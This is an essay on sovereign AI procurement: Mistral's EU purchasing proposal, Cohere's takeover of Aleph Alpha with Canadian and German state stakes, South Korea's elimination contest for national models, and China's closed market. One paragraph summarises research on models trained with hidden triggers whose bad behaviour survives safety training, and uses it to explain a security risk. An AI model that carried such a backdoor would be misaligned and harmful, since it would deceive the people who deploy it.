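On August 24 Mistral announced an agreement with HUMAIN, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025. They plan to develop models for cybersecurity, voice and Arabic, and to sell together to regulated industries in the kingdom. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* values the collaboration in the "hundreds of millions of Euros" but does not specify who pays whom, and it describes several parts of the agreement as things the companies will "explore" or "pursue". HUMAIN also works with Nvidia, Amazon and xAI, so Mistral is one of several foreign suppliers. It is useful to the Saudis because its open weights can stay in the country if relations deteriorate.

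In that announcement, Mistral defines sovereign AI as AI that keeps data, models, computing and operations under the customer's control. The definition does not require the supplier to share the customer's nationality, since that would prevent Mistral from selling sovereign AI in Riyadh.

In its policy paper *European AI: A playbook to own it*, Mistral AI proposes that EU institutions use European AI for their internal work, justify any exception and spend at least €20 million a year on it. For strategic sectors, including AI, Mistral wants public buyers across the EU to prefer companies under European control. To qualify, a bidder would need to have its seat and do a material part of its work in the EU, and have no outside owner with decisive influence. Buyers could go elsewhere if no suitable European product existed, if the need was urgent or if their systems required it.

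Mistral argues that public buying, worth €2 trillion a year, could give European companies the scale they lack. It also argues that European control would protect citizens' data and reduce the risk of disruption from abroad. By its count, Europe imports 80% of its digital technology. Mensch told the National Assembly that one of Europe's weaknesses was its failure to use public procurement as an industrial weapon, according to Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*.

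Mistral would be the main beneficiary of the protection it is asking for. Europe has so few developers of large models that a rule favouring European bidders could leave a ministry with one serious offer. That bidder would know it had no serious rival, so taxpayers would pay a higher price and civil servants would work with a weaker tool. Governments usually defend sheltering a young industry on the grounds that it will outgrow the need, but a company that can raise €3 billion and win customers in 20 countries without a legal preference doesn't obviously need one.

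Mistral can fairly defend its consistency by pointing out that the United States already tells its agencies to favour American AI, and that European firms competing against protected rivals at home and abroad are at a disadvantage unrelated to their products. It could add that a cut-off would simultaneously harm everyone who depends on a foreign model, and that no single office considers this shared harm when it buys the best tool for its own staff. That argument justifies paying extra to keep a European supplier in business. It is much stronger for a ministry's essential systems than for an assistant that tidies up meeting notes, and Mistral's proposal covers both.

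The proposal might also protect Mistral less than critics fear, because the control test applies to the bidding company rather than the model it offers. A Dutch hosting firm could pass the test with a Chinese or American open-weight model run in its own data centre, while Microsoft would fail it even if it were reselling Mistral's model.

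## Aleph Alpha and Cohere as government suppliers behind the frontier

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, four years before Mistral. The company aimed to be Europe's answer to OpenAI. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto the same year. Both companies trained their own models and sold them to organisations that wanted to keep their data private. Aleph Alpha stopped competing on general models in 2024, and Cohere agreed to take it over in 2026. Governments supported both companies, but mostly in ways other than buying their products.

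### Half a billion dollars, less than a quarter of it equity

Aleph Alpha released its Luminous models in 2022 and compared the largest with OpenAI's GPT-3. After ChatGPT appeared, German politicians took a great interest in the company. In November 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, joined the announcement. The investors included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland.

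According to later German press reports, about €110 million of that sum was equity, about €300 million was research funding from the Schwarz side, and the remainder was orders that investors had promised to place. Research grants are usually tied to a purpose, and a company has to do the work to earn money from orders. So Aleph Alpha had perhaps €110 million (about $120 million) to spend as it liked, less than Google is estimated to have spent on computing for a single model, Gemini Ultra, in the same year.

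Aleph Alpha's sales could not fill the gap. Its 2023 revenue was under €1 million, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal 中财网.

### What the German authorities bought

The city of Heidelberg put an Aleph Alpha chatbot called Lumi on its website in 2022 to answer residents' questions. In 2023 the state of Baden-Württemberg began testing F13, an assistant that summarised documents and helped officials draft memos. Both were useful demonstrations, but they were trials. Germany has 16 states and more than 10,000 municipalities, and they mostly buy their own software, so success in one state did not bring orders from others. No German rule reserved this work for a domestic developer, so an authority that wanted a tool like F13 could get something similar from Microsoft.

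In August 2024 Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, a set of tools for building and checking AI applications on the customer's own terms. Andrulis explained the change to Bloomberg the following month, saying that "just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model" and that it did not justify the investment. The company continued to research small models and European languages. In 2025 it described a new way for models to break up text, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reports is meant to help with languages that are rare in a model's training data.

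Baden-Württemberg published the code for its F13 assistant in 2025 so that other authorities could run and change it. This was sensible, because the state no longer depends on one company to keep the assistant running. Publishing the code also made it much easier for the state, Aleph Alpha's best-known customer, to switch suppliers.

### The Schwarz Group's money

Between 2023 and 2026, Aleph Alpha owed its survival less to any ministry than to the retailer Schwarz Group, which invested in the company and funded its research. Schwarz also owns a cloud business, STACKIT, and is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. A model company with contacts in the ministries would bring STACKIT the kind of customers it wants.

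The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, had to step down as chief executive only months before the sale to Cohere. *Why Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha* says that 250 people remained and that the change of course and his departure had left the company's strategy less clear.

### How Cohere came to sell sovereignty

Cohere came to serve the same customers from a different starting point. In its submission to the *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), it called itself "a frontier foundational model developer", stressed that it trained all its models in-house, and listed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as its competitors. When it announced its latest funding round, Cohere (2026) called itself "a leading provider of sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments".

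Cohere's early customers included makers of writing tools, but Sacra, an investment research firm, describes a shift towards banks, telecoms companies, manufacturers and public bodies. Cohere sells most of them private deployments, in which the model runs on the customer's own servers or in a sealed-off part of a rented cloud, and Cohere does not see the data. In 2025 the company said these made up about 85% of its business.

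Banks have their own reasons to want this product, so Cohere could build it for private buyers first and offer it to governments later, whereas Aleph Alpha started with governments.

### Canada invests more than it buys

In December 2024 Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million (about $170 million) for computing, under a national programme to build AI capacity at home. That was more than Cohere then earned in a year. The money was to buy time in a new Ontario data centre that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, would operate. In August 2025 the government signed an unfunded memorandum with Cohere on using its AI in the public service.

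Then, on October 29, 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would buy up to C$1.6 billion (about $1.14 billion) of Cohere's shares. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) calls this a commercial investment, made alongside Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the Schwarz Group. Canada will pay in stages, checking progress against a list of promises.

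| Date | Government | What it gave | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Canada | Up to C$240 million for computing | Computing capacity in Canada |
| August 2025 | Canada | A memorandum | Joint work on AI in the public service |
| June 2026 | Québec | A memorandum | The same, for the province |
| October 2026 | Canada | Up to C$1.6 billion for shares | 1,000 technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing in Canada by 2030, a Canadian headquarters |
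| November 2026 | Germany | €1 for a share | Jobs, research and investment in Germany |

The October deal is partly a subsidy, because a private investor would not ask Cohere to create 1,000 jobs in a particular country. A private investor would probably object if the company spent money on that instead of on something more profitable. But Canada gets shares, so taxpayers may make money if Cohere does well.

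Cohere must also spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing in Canada, which is more than the government is giving it. Much of this spending will presumably go on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia, which is also a Cohere shareholder, will get a good part of the money that Ottawa is spending on Canadian independence in AI.

The money will not bring Cohere to the frontier. Cohere is promising to spend at least C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) over four years, and Anthropic now spends that much on computing in about eleven days. Cohere can spend more than the minimum, and can spend elsewhere. Carney's office expects the money to let the company develop "far more advanced models and products", which suggests that its present ones are well behind.

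### Revenue, and how little of it seems to be public

Cohere reported annual recurring revenue of $240 million for the end of 2025. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that this revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026, but gives no dollar figure. Cohere had passed $100 million in May 2025, so its recurring revenue in September 2025 must have been between $100 million and $240 million. Growth of 165% would bring that to between about $265 million and $640 million in September 2026. Press reports in autumn 2025 put recurring revenue at about $150 million, which would imply roughly $400 million a year later.

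Cohere counts 300 customers, including Bell, Fujitsu and the banks RBC and TD, and says this is 20 times as many as a year earlier. It would then have had about 15 customers at a time when it was already earning $150 million, which is hard to believe. Perhaps it has changed what it counts as a customer.

Cohere has not published the share of its revenue that comes from governments, but the available evidence suggests it is small. The federal memorandum carried no money, and *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes an agreement to explore uses of AI. If public bodies paid Cohere a total of $20 million a year, which would be a lot for such arrangements, that would be 5% of $400 million in revenue.

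Investors nevertheless value Cohere at C$35.7 billion, including the new money. That is about 60 times its recurring revenue on the middle estimate, compared with 24 times for Mistral, whose ratio is based on a revenue target it has not yet reached. I would not read too much into either ratio in this market, but one explanation for the gap is that Cohere's investors expect Ottawa not to let it fail. The government owns a stake in the company and has called it a national success, so letting it fail would be awkward.

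### Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced in April 2026 that they would combine, and signed the final agreement on September 16. They present the deal as a merger, but *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that a person familiar with it told BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha. *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, on the investment blog hightechinvesting, cites a Handelsblatt report that Cohere's shareholders will get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%.

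At the $20 billion valuation newspapers gave the combined company in April, Aleph Alpha's 10% is worth $2 billion. If the split follows the two companies' revenues, as the blog guesses, Cohere's $240 million implies about $27 million for Aleph Alpha, up from less than €1 million in 2023. That is possible, but Cohere was probably also paying for introductions. SiliconANGLE reports that Aleph Alpha named its public-sector customers as a major reason for the deal. German authorities had paid Aleph Alpha very little, but having them as customers made the company worth buying. The deal also brought in the Schwarz Group. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) promises €500 million of "structured financing" for the combined company, which will run its sovereign service on STACKIT.

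The combined company will keep the name Cohere and have more than 1,000 staff, headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a research centre in Heidelberg. Cohere is making Weinbach its chief research officer. The deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies signed it, and neither company appears to have announced its completion by early December.

On November 26 Germany's digital ministry confirmed that the federal government would take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro. Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, reports that the stake carries extensive special rights and that the government is considering a larger one. In return, Cohere commits to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany. Canada has asked for much the same commitments at home. Cohere can keep both sets of promises while it is growing, but if it has to close a research centre, each government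 will have a contract it can invoke.

Germany has also changed what it means by a sovereign supplier. Fortune reported in June that Gomez argues democracies should stop renting critical AI from a handful of foreign providers, but Cohere is itself a foreign provider to a German ministry. Cohere still has some case for counting as sovereign, because the ministry can run the model in a German building and the state has its special share. That case depends on contracts and trust in Canada. Cohere's German arm would probably not qualify under the preference that Mistral wants the EU to adopt, which requires bidders to be under European control.

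### Selling control around someone else's model

Frosst calls building a large model from scratch "a wildly complicated engineering problem" in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026). Most of Cohere's customers might be equally happy with a company that didn't build its own model. Such a company would download an open-weight model, train it further on the customer's documents, install it on servers the customer controls, connect it to the customer's records, and test the result. When a better open model came out, the company would tune and test that one instead.

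Connecting models to customers' systems can be lucrative. Palantir, which offers other companies' models in its catalogue, has revenue roughly ten times Cohere's present rate. On a smaller scale, the Swiss email company Proton in 2025 launched Lumo, an assistant that runs on open models from several developers, and markets it on privacy.

A supplier can save a lot of money by adapting open models instead of training its own. If Cohere spreads its Canadian computing commitment over four years, it will spend about $300 million a year, or $1 million for each of its 300 customers, though not all of that is for training. A competitor that spent $30 million a year adapting open models would need only $100,000 from each of 300 customers to cover that expense. It could also choose the strongest open model available, while Cohere's customers get Cohere's own models, so a ministry might well get a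 better model from the competitor.

As with any model run on the buyer's own machines, the data would stay on site and nobody abroad could switch the model off. This would give the buyer sovereignty over its files and daily operations.

A supplier that builds on open-weight models is vulnerable because it depends on other developers to keep releasing new ones. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, withheld the rights to its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from companies based in the EU. A European supplier that had built its product on Llama would have had to look elsewhere for its next model. It could find one today, because several developers publish strong models, but the leading ones are Chinese, and any developer can stop publishing.

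Adapting a downloaded model also carries a security risk. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave badly when they saw a particular trigger, and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A supplier that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore cannot be sure it has removed any such behaviour. This matters far more for a defence ministry than for a town hall's chatbot. Suppliers that train their own models reduce the risk, but still face some of it if they use text from the open internet.

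A state may also want to keep people who know how to train models, in case open models stop being released. That is a fair reason to fund a laboratory, but a poor one for making every office use its product.

Buyers have more choice when suppliers can adapt existing models, because any competent software firm can do this. A sovereignty rule that covers only the supplier's ownership and the location of the servers could therefore leave a ministry with a dozen bidders. Also requiring a home-grown model would make the rule much more restrictive, and Cohere and Aleph Alpha's remaining researchers stand to gain from that requirement.

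### Why Aleph Alpha gave up on general models

Andrulis's explanation was that the market would not pay for a model just because it was European. The figures support him. Aleph Alpha's revenue was below €1 million, and even 50 times that would not have paid for one training run on the scale of Gemini Ultra. German authorities were buying slowly and in small amounts, and the French state has hardly spent more on Mistral's civilian products. If he is right, no management could have financed a frontier model from government orders.

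Mistral started four years after Aleph Alpha, sold to the same continent, and was ahead within months of its first release. It published its weights, won over developers, and signed banks and a shipping company, while Aleph Alpha kept Luminous closed. Cohere, the same age as Aleph Alpha, also found its customers in business. Aleph Alpha had a head start, rich industrial shareholders and the goodwill of the federal government, but it had almost nothing to sell that private companies preferred to the alternatives. That looks like a failure of the product or of the people selling it.

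Both accounts are probably right about different things. Government demand was too small to sustain any of these companies, and Mistral and Cohere survived because they had other customers. Weak public demand explains why Aleph Alpha needed private customers, but not why it failed to find them. The low revenue figure also slightly exaggerates the case against government buyers, because it is for 2023, when few organisations anywhere were paying much for this technology.

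Aleph Alpha's records could settle more of this. If authorities tested its software, liked it and then took two years to find the money, slow government was to blame. If they chose OpenAI's models through Microsoft instead, the product was to blame. Comparing Luminous with other models trained on the same amount of computing would also help. A poor result would suggest that the laboratory was at fault, while a good one would suggest that it had too little computing.

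If Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha closes, Cohere will sell to the same German authorities with a stronger model, more money and the federal government as a shareholder. Large orders in 2027 and 2028 would suggest that Aleph Alpha's product had held back sales, though the federal stake might explain some of those orders. If the authorities keep running trials instead, Aleph Alpha was less to blame than it now appears.

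## South Korea and China: protected national markets with several suppliers

South Korea and China each have several capable AI developers, while a ministry in France or Canada that insists on a national supplier has little choice beyond Mistral or Cohere. Both the Korean and Chinese governments protect their developers from foreign competition, Korea in a few parts of the market and China in almost all of it, but the companies still compete hard with one another. Korea's science ministry runs a contest that eliminates teams on a schedule, while Chinese companies drop out when they run short of money or customers.

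### Five Korean teams and a cut every six months

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to develop a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In August it chose five teams: Naver Cloud, part of the company behind Korea's main search engine; the mobile operator SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI, which grew out of a games company; and the start-up Upstage. It turned down five others, including Kakao, KT and the small company Motif Technologies.

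The ministry offered help with chips, data and staff, but not every team got all three. According to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, Upstage, NC AI and LG could each use 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver got no chips in the first year because the ministry was already paying them to lease chips to the project. The ministry planned to spend 10 billion won ($7 million) on data for the teams to share and 20 billion won on broadcast video, and it gave each team 2.8 billion won for its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for help with staff, and the state agreed to pay the salaries and research costs of researchers the company recruited abroad.

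Teams also earned marks for letting other companies use their models commercially. This limits what a winner can charge, because a rival can host the same model for less.

The plan was to test the models every six months and drop one team each time until two remained. In the first round, which ended in January 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. According to Digital Today, half the benchmark points came from 13 internationally known tests, a quarter from a Korean agency's tests of mathematics, knowledge and safety, and the last quarter from tests that compared each team's model with a foreign model the team had chosen as its target. Ten outside experts studied the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 AI specialists tried websites built on the models. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7.

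| Team | First round, January 2026 | Benchmark index, August 2026 | Position after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | First | 31 | In the third round |
| SK Telecom | Advanced | 35 | In the third round |
| Upstage | Advanced | 37 | In the third round |
| Motif Technologies | Joined afterwards | 47 | Out since August |
| Naver Cloud | Failed the independence test | Not entered | Out since January |
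| NC AI | Lowest total | Not entered | Out since January |

### Naver's borrowed encoder

The ministry dropped two teams in January instead of one. NC AI had the lowest total score. Naver ranked in the top four, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent.

Under the contest rules, a Korean team must do everything from designing the model to pre-training it. Teams may use open-source designs and code, but they must reset the model's weights and do the training themselves. They must also disclose what they borrowed and be free to keep developing the model without restrictions from a foreign licence.

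Naver had used the vision encoder from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers a language model can process. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver had kept the weights of its video and audio encoders unchanged. He said there was no licensing problem, but the project required training from scratch. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was a minor share of the work. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun.

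Other teams faced similar accusations. Around New Year, the head of another Korean start-up alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one made by Zhipu, a Chinese company. Upstage opened its training records to the public, and its accuser apologised.

The ministry had a reasonable case against Naver. A state that pays companies to learn how to train models should check that they trained them, and an encoder with Chinese weights could carry behaviour that no Korean developer had put there. A team that had trained every component itself could also fairly have complained if Naver had advanced. But Naver could have replaced the encoder without changing the rest of the model. The ministry also conceded that its rules needed more detail when it promised clearer guidelines for the next round on what "from scratch" meant, perhaps with partial marks. It could have deducted points in January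 instead of eliminating one of the country's most experienced developers over a component that Naver built itself within months.

The ministry then opened one extra place, and the two losers could apply for it. Naver said it was "not reviewing" a second attempt, according to Digital Today. Motif, which the ministry had rejected in 2025, joined instead.

### How the best benchmark score came last

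In the second round, the ministry used an outside measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and office work into one score. Motif's model scored 47, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, while LG, which had ranked first in January, scored 31, but the ministry eliminated Motif on August 18.

The explanation lies partly in the weights. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, with 15 for the Korean agency's tests, 35 for experts and 25 for users. In *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Lee (2026) reports Motif's complaint that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four. Simple scaling gives the same result:

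(47 − 31) × 25 / 100 = 4

The ministry's choice of formula may well have decided which team was eliminated. Under this formula, a team needs an index score of 100 to earn all 25 points, so the four teams would have earned only about 8 to 12 each. If the ministry had instead given the best team full marks and scaled the others against it, Motif would have had 25 points and LG about 16.5. Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) gives the gaps between the best and worst teams as 2.4 points in the expert assessment and 5 in the user evaluation. Even if Motif had come last in both and LG first, Motif would have trailed by 7.4 points there, less than its 8.5-point lead on the index. It could then have finished behind LG only by doing worse on the Korean agency's tests.

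The ministry defended the result by saying it had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them beforehand. It had also decided to put more weight on practical use, where it said Motif was weaker. Some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the tests, so the ministry consulted Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry did not count the suspicion against the company. Motif said it was not trying to reverse the result, but wanted detailed scores and an explanation of the expert marks. It also asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing, which matters because Motif is much less well known than LG or SK Telecom.

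Specialists disagreed about what the third round should measure. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, 서 (2026) quotes Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, who would use a foreign index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30% of the score. He argued that the national budget would otherwise be spent on optimising for a foreign leaderboard. The ministry's 25% weighting was already within his range. He also wanted to replace impressions of usability with figures such as response time and running cost. This second suggestion would have helped more, because developers can prepare for a measured target and accept losing on it.

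### A prize that may lose its value

The three remaining teams are competing for two places, which the ministry expects to award in February 2027. Each team gets about 1,000 B200 chips on loan for the second half of 2026. The ministry values each loan at about 40 billion won (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). The three loans total 120 billion won, or roughly $90 million, which is less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a day.

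By August the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was publicly questioning whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changed every three to six months. In October his ministry confirmed a separate programme for frontier models, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in funding from March 2027. This is about 39 times the chip support for the third round, and close to what Mistral raised from investors in September. Bae now describes the older contest as a way to spread AI through industry and the public sector, with models closer to the open-weight ones that people use globally.

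The change makes winning the contest less valuable. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, argues in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that once Korea has a frontier model, companies and public bodies will choose it over the contest winners' models. Bae answers that not every industrial task needs a massive model, and that cost, speed and security matter too. He is right about many tasks, but a ministry that wants a small, cheap model can already download one, so a contest winner needs some other advantage, such as better Korean or a preference in public purchasing. The government is considering incentives for finalists that join the frontier programme.

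### What Korean public offices use

When the ministry chose the five teams, it promised them the title "K-AI Company" and support for using their models in public services, defence and security. It promised to help them find customers but did not promise a quantity of orders.

South Korea's firmest purchasing rule favours Korean models in general. The government plans a free chatbot for the whole population, "AI for All", and will help the operators with chips and running costs. They must use Korean models for at least 80% of the service. In *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*, 박 (2026) adds that bidders score higher the more Korean models they use, and may use foreign ones only where no Korean model can do the job. The organisers expected about ten consortia to bid, so the rule protects a group of suppliers that still compete with one another for the contract. It gives Korea's developers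 a large audience at public expense. Users can still switch to ChatGPT if they find the Korean service worse, which keeps some pressure on quality.

The government has been less strict about which models its own staff use. Its shared AI platform for officials, on trial since November 2025, offers 11 models, seven of them foreign, according to 서 (2026), in *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니*. The foreign models include OpenAI's open-weight model, Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron and several versions of Google's Gemma. The four Korean models come from Upstage, LG, Samsung and Naver. None of the 11 is Chinese, although Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models. An industry source told the reporter that foreign models would be hard to replace at once.

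Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud operate the platform. Naver therefore supplies officials with whole American models alongside its own, although the ministry had dropped it from the contest for using one Chinese component. The two decisions are consistent if the contest is meant to build skill and the platform is meant to get work done. The platform may be the better business for Naver, because Naver decides which models to install for its users, much as Palantir does for the US military, and can replace them without losing the customer.

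Korean models are also being used for smaller public projects. In May the ministry announced that Upstage's model would help officials examine research budgets, and that local governments were using Korean AI to help care for elderly people who live alone, Digital Today reported. Some of this work has already gone to companies that lost the contest.

### China closes its market from both sides

Foreign AI companies can sell in Korea, and Korean suppliers must match them everywhere except in a few public programmes. China has hardly any foreign competitors.

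Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register. Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The standard covers crime, discrimination and challenges to the political system. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services. A company that builds its service on someone else's model must use a registered model.

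A foreign company may apply in principle, but it would have to train its model to satisfy the censors and submit to the regulator's supervision. Foreign brands have found it easier to work with a Chinese partner, as Apple did when it chose Alibaba for the AI features on iPhones in China.

American suppliers also stay out of China by choice. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT there, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who had been using its models through its API. Zhipu, Baidu and Alibaba immediately offered them free usage if they switched. In September 2025 Anthropic, citing national security, refused service to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms.

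The registration rules apply only to services for the public, so a state oil company could run an unregistered foreign model for its own engineers without breaking them. It could not buy Claude, because Anthropic would not sell to it, but it could download Llama, which the American restrictions do not stop. The barrier around China is therefore weakest against American open-weight models, though Chinese open-weight models have become at least as good.

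### How DeepSeek reached the district office

Chinese authorities were trying domestic models before 2025, but mostly bought them one project at a time. That changed after DeepSeek, a laboratory funded by a hedge fund in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, and its licence let anyone install it for free.

Within about a month, the three state telecoms operators had added DeepSeek to their clouds, and large state companies and dozens of local governments had announced that they were using it. The Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek to handle work such as checking documents and sorting residents' requests. Officials hurried to adopt the model because it cost nothing to license and could run on Huawei's chips inside a government network. The country's leaders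 were also visibly proud of it, so a local official who adopted it that February was unlikely to be criticised.

Some of these announcements probably described little more than a chat window. In October 2025 the internet regulator and the state planning agency issued guidance on large models in government that warned against wasteful projects and told counties and smaller authorities that they should generally reuse the models and computing of the province or city above them. This saves money, but it replaces many small contracts with fewer large ones, so a supplier that loses a province's contract now also loses its counties.

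### Purchasing rules and who gets paid

China's Government Procurement Law has required public bodies since 2003 to buy domestic goods and services when suitable ones are available on reasonable terms. Since January 2026, buyers choosing between Chinese-made and foreign-made goods have deducted 20% from the price of the Chinese-made ones before comparing bids. A Chinese server offered at 100 yuan counts as 80, so it beats an imported one at 85. The rule covers equipment but not AI models, and goods from a foreign company's Chinese factory can qualify.

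State-owned companies mostly buy under other rules. According to press reports, a confidential 2022 order known as Document 79 required them to replace the foreign software in their offices by 2027. Together these rules exclude foreign suppliers, but they do not specify which Chinese model to buy.

DeepSeek earned little from its popularity with the Chinese government. A district government that installs downloaded weights pays DeepSeek nothing. It pays a cloud company for hosting, or Huawei or another manufacturer for a server with the model preinstalled, and perhaps a contractor to connect the model to the district's files.

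The published tenders support this. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has long sold to Chinese schools, courts and hospitals, reported that it won 91 large-model projects worth 848 million yuan (about $117 million) in 2024, more than any other developer by number and by value. It was not widely thought to have the best model, but it had local sales offices, long relationships with officials and staff to do the installation. Tender announcements cover only part of the market, since many awards have no published price and companies often buy without a public tender. They also include hardware and integration, so the size of an award is a poor guide to what the buyer paid for the model.

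### A price war with no foreigners in it

Chinese AI companies competed with one another on price while already protected from competition with OpenAI. In May 2024 DeepSeek launched its V2 model at 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million tokens read. Within about two weeks ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan, and Alibaba cut the price of one of its Qwen models by 97.5%, from 20 yuan to 0.5. Baidu made two of its smaller models free, and Tencent did the same with one.

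In 2017 Tencent's cloud business won a contract from the city of Xiamen by bidding 0.01 yuan, presumably to win later business. AI suppliers used the same reasoning when they later made one-dollar offers to American agencies.

Even in a protected market, China's AI suppliers could not stop undercutting one another. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can subsidize cheap AI with income from shopping, games and advertising, which the independent developers lack. Zhipu, which earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, had revenue of 312 million yuan in 2024 and lost nearly 3 billion. Its rival MiniMax found most of its customers abroad.

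Prices may not stay this low. In February 2026 Zhipu raised the price of its subscription for programmers by at least 30%, which suggests that a developer with a good enough product can charge for it even in a crowded market. The increase hardly matters to a ministry that installed open weights. It would pay more only if the developers stopped publishing new weights.

### What becomes of quality, price and the losers

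China's crowded market has produced better models than Korea's so far, and the open-weight models that Bae wants Korea's winners to approach are largely Chinese. China also has a far larger market, many more researchers, and a hedge fund that happened to finance DeepSeek, so the barrier does not account for all of this lead. Its developers also publish their weights for foreigners to test, so they compete with American models abroad, though rarely at home. Korea's contest has still been useful. The ministry says the gap between its teams and the world's best narrowed between the first and second rounds, and the contest brought a small company like Motif chips and attention it might not otherwise have had.

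The cost of supporting suppliers also falls on different groups in the two countries. In Korea, the government lends the teams chips at taxpayers' expense, and because the models are open, government offices can use them without paying for a licence. In China, investors and the big internet companies have covered much of the suppliers' losses, while public buyers have paid low prices. Korea's method of dropping teams is easier to justify when chips are scarce, because five half-equipped teams would probably train five weak models. Its weakness is that a committee decides which teams stop, on a fixed date and with a formula, and a wrong decision takes chips away from a good model.

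The eliminated Korean companies are still in business. 남 (2026), in *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*, quotes an industry official who had feared that customers would think these companies lacked technical ability, but found Naver, NC AI and Motif taking their models into defence, shipbuilding and robotics. In June Naver published an encoder that it had trained itself and a small model for combining drone footage, radio traffic and documents on a battlefield (Naver, *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*, 2026). Motif has fewer other businesses to rely on, and the ministry told it to apply for the same programmes as everyone else.

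In China, suppliers that lose out are not publicly announced or scored. 01.AI, investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, stopped training the largest models around the beginning of 2025 and began helping companies install DeepSeek's instead. Baichuan, once among the best-funded developers, narrowed its work to medicine. Like Aleph Alpha, 01.AI concluded that it could not afford to keep building general models. Switching was easier for its customers than it would have been for a German ministry, because they could move to another domestic supplier the same week.

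## American companies' sovereign AI offers abroad and the June 2026 cut-off

China shuts out American AI companies almost entirely, but most other countries' rules only put them at a disadvantage, and the companies have responded by marketing their own products as a way to achieve sovereignty. In November 2023 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Paris that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Most countries would need Nvidia's chips to do so. Microsoft had already backed a French-run sovereign cloud in 2021. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have since expanded their sovereignty offers, and OpenAI started a programme in 2025. All of these offers depend on American technology staying available to foreigners, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it might not.

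### How Stanford surveyed the offers

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI made the broadest survey of this business, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They used public announcements by the five American companies to count the projects that the companies or their partners marketed as sovereignty products. An Nvidia project counted only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory". An ordinary AWS data centre that keeps a customer's data in the country did not count, because AWS didn't market it that way.

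The survey is therefore a better guide to what companies advertise than to what customers use. It may count an announced project before it is running, and it may classify two similar data centres differently because of their names. The researchers looked only at flagship programmes and didn't try to map the disconnected systems, many of which are secret. They also didn't test whether any of the controls work.

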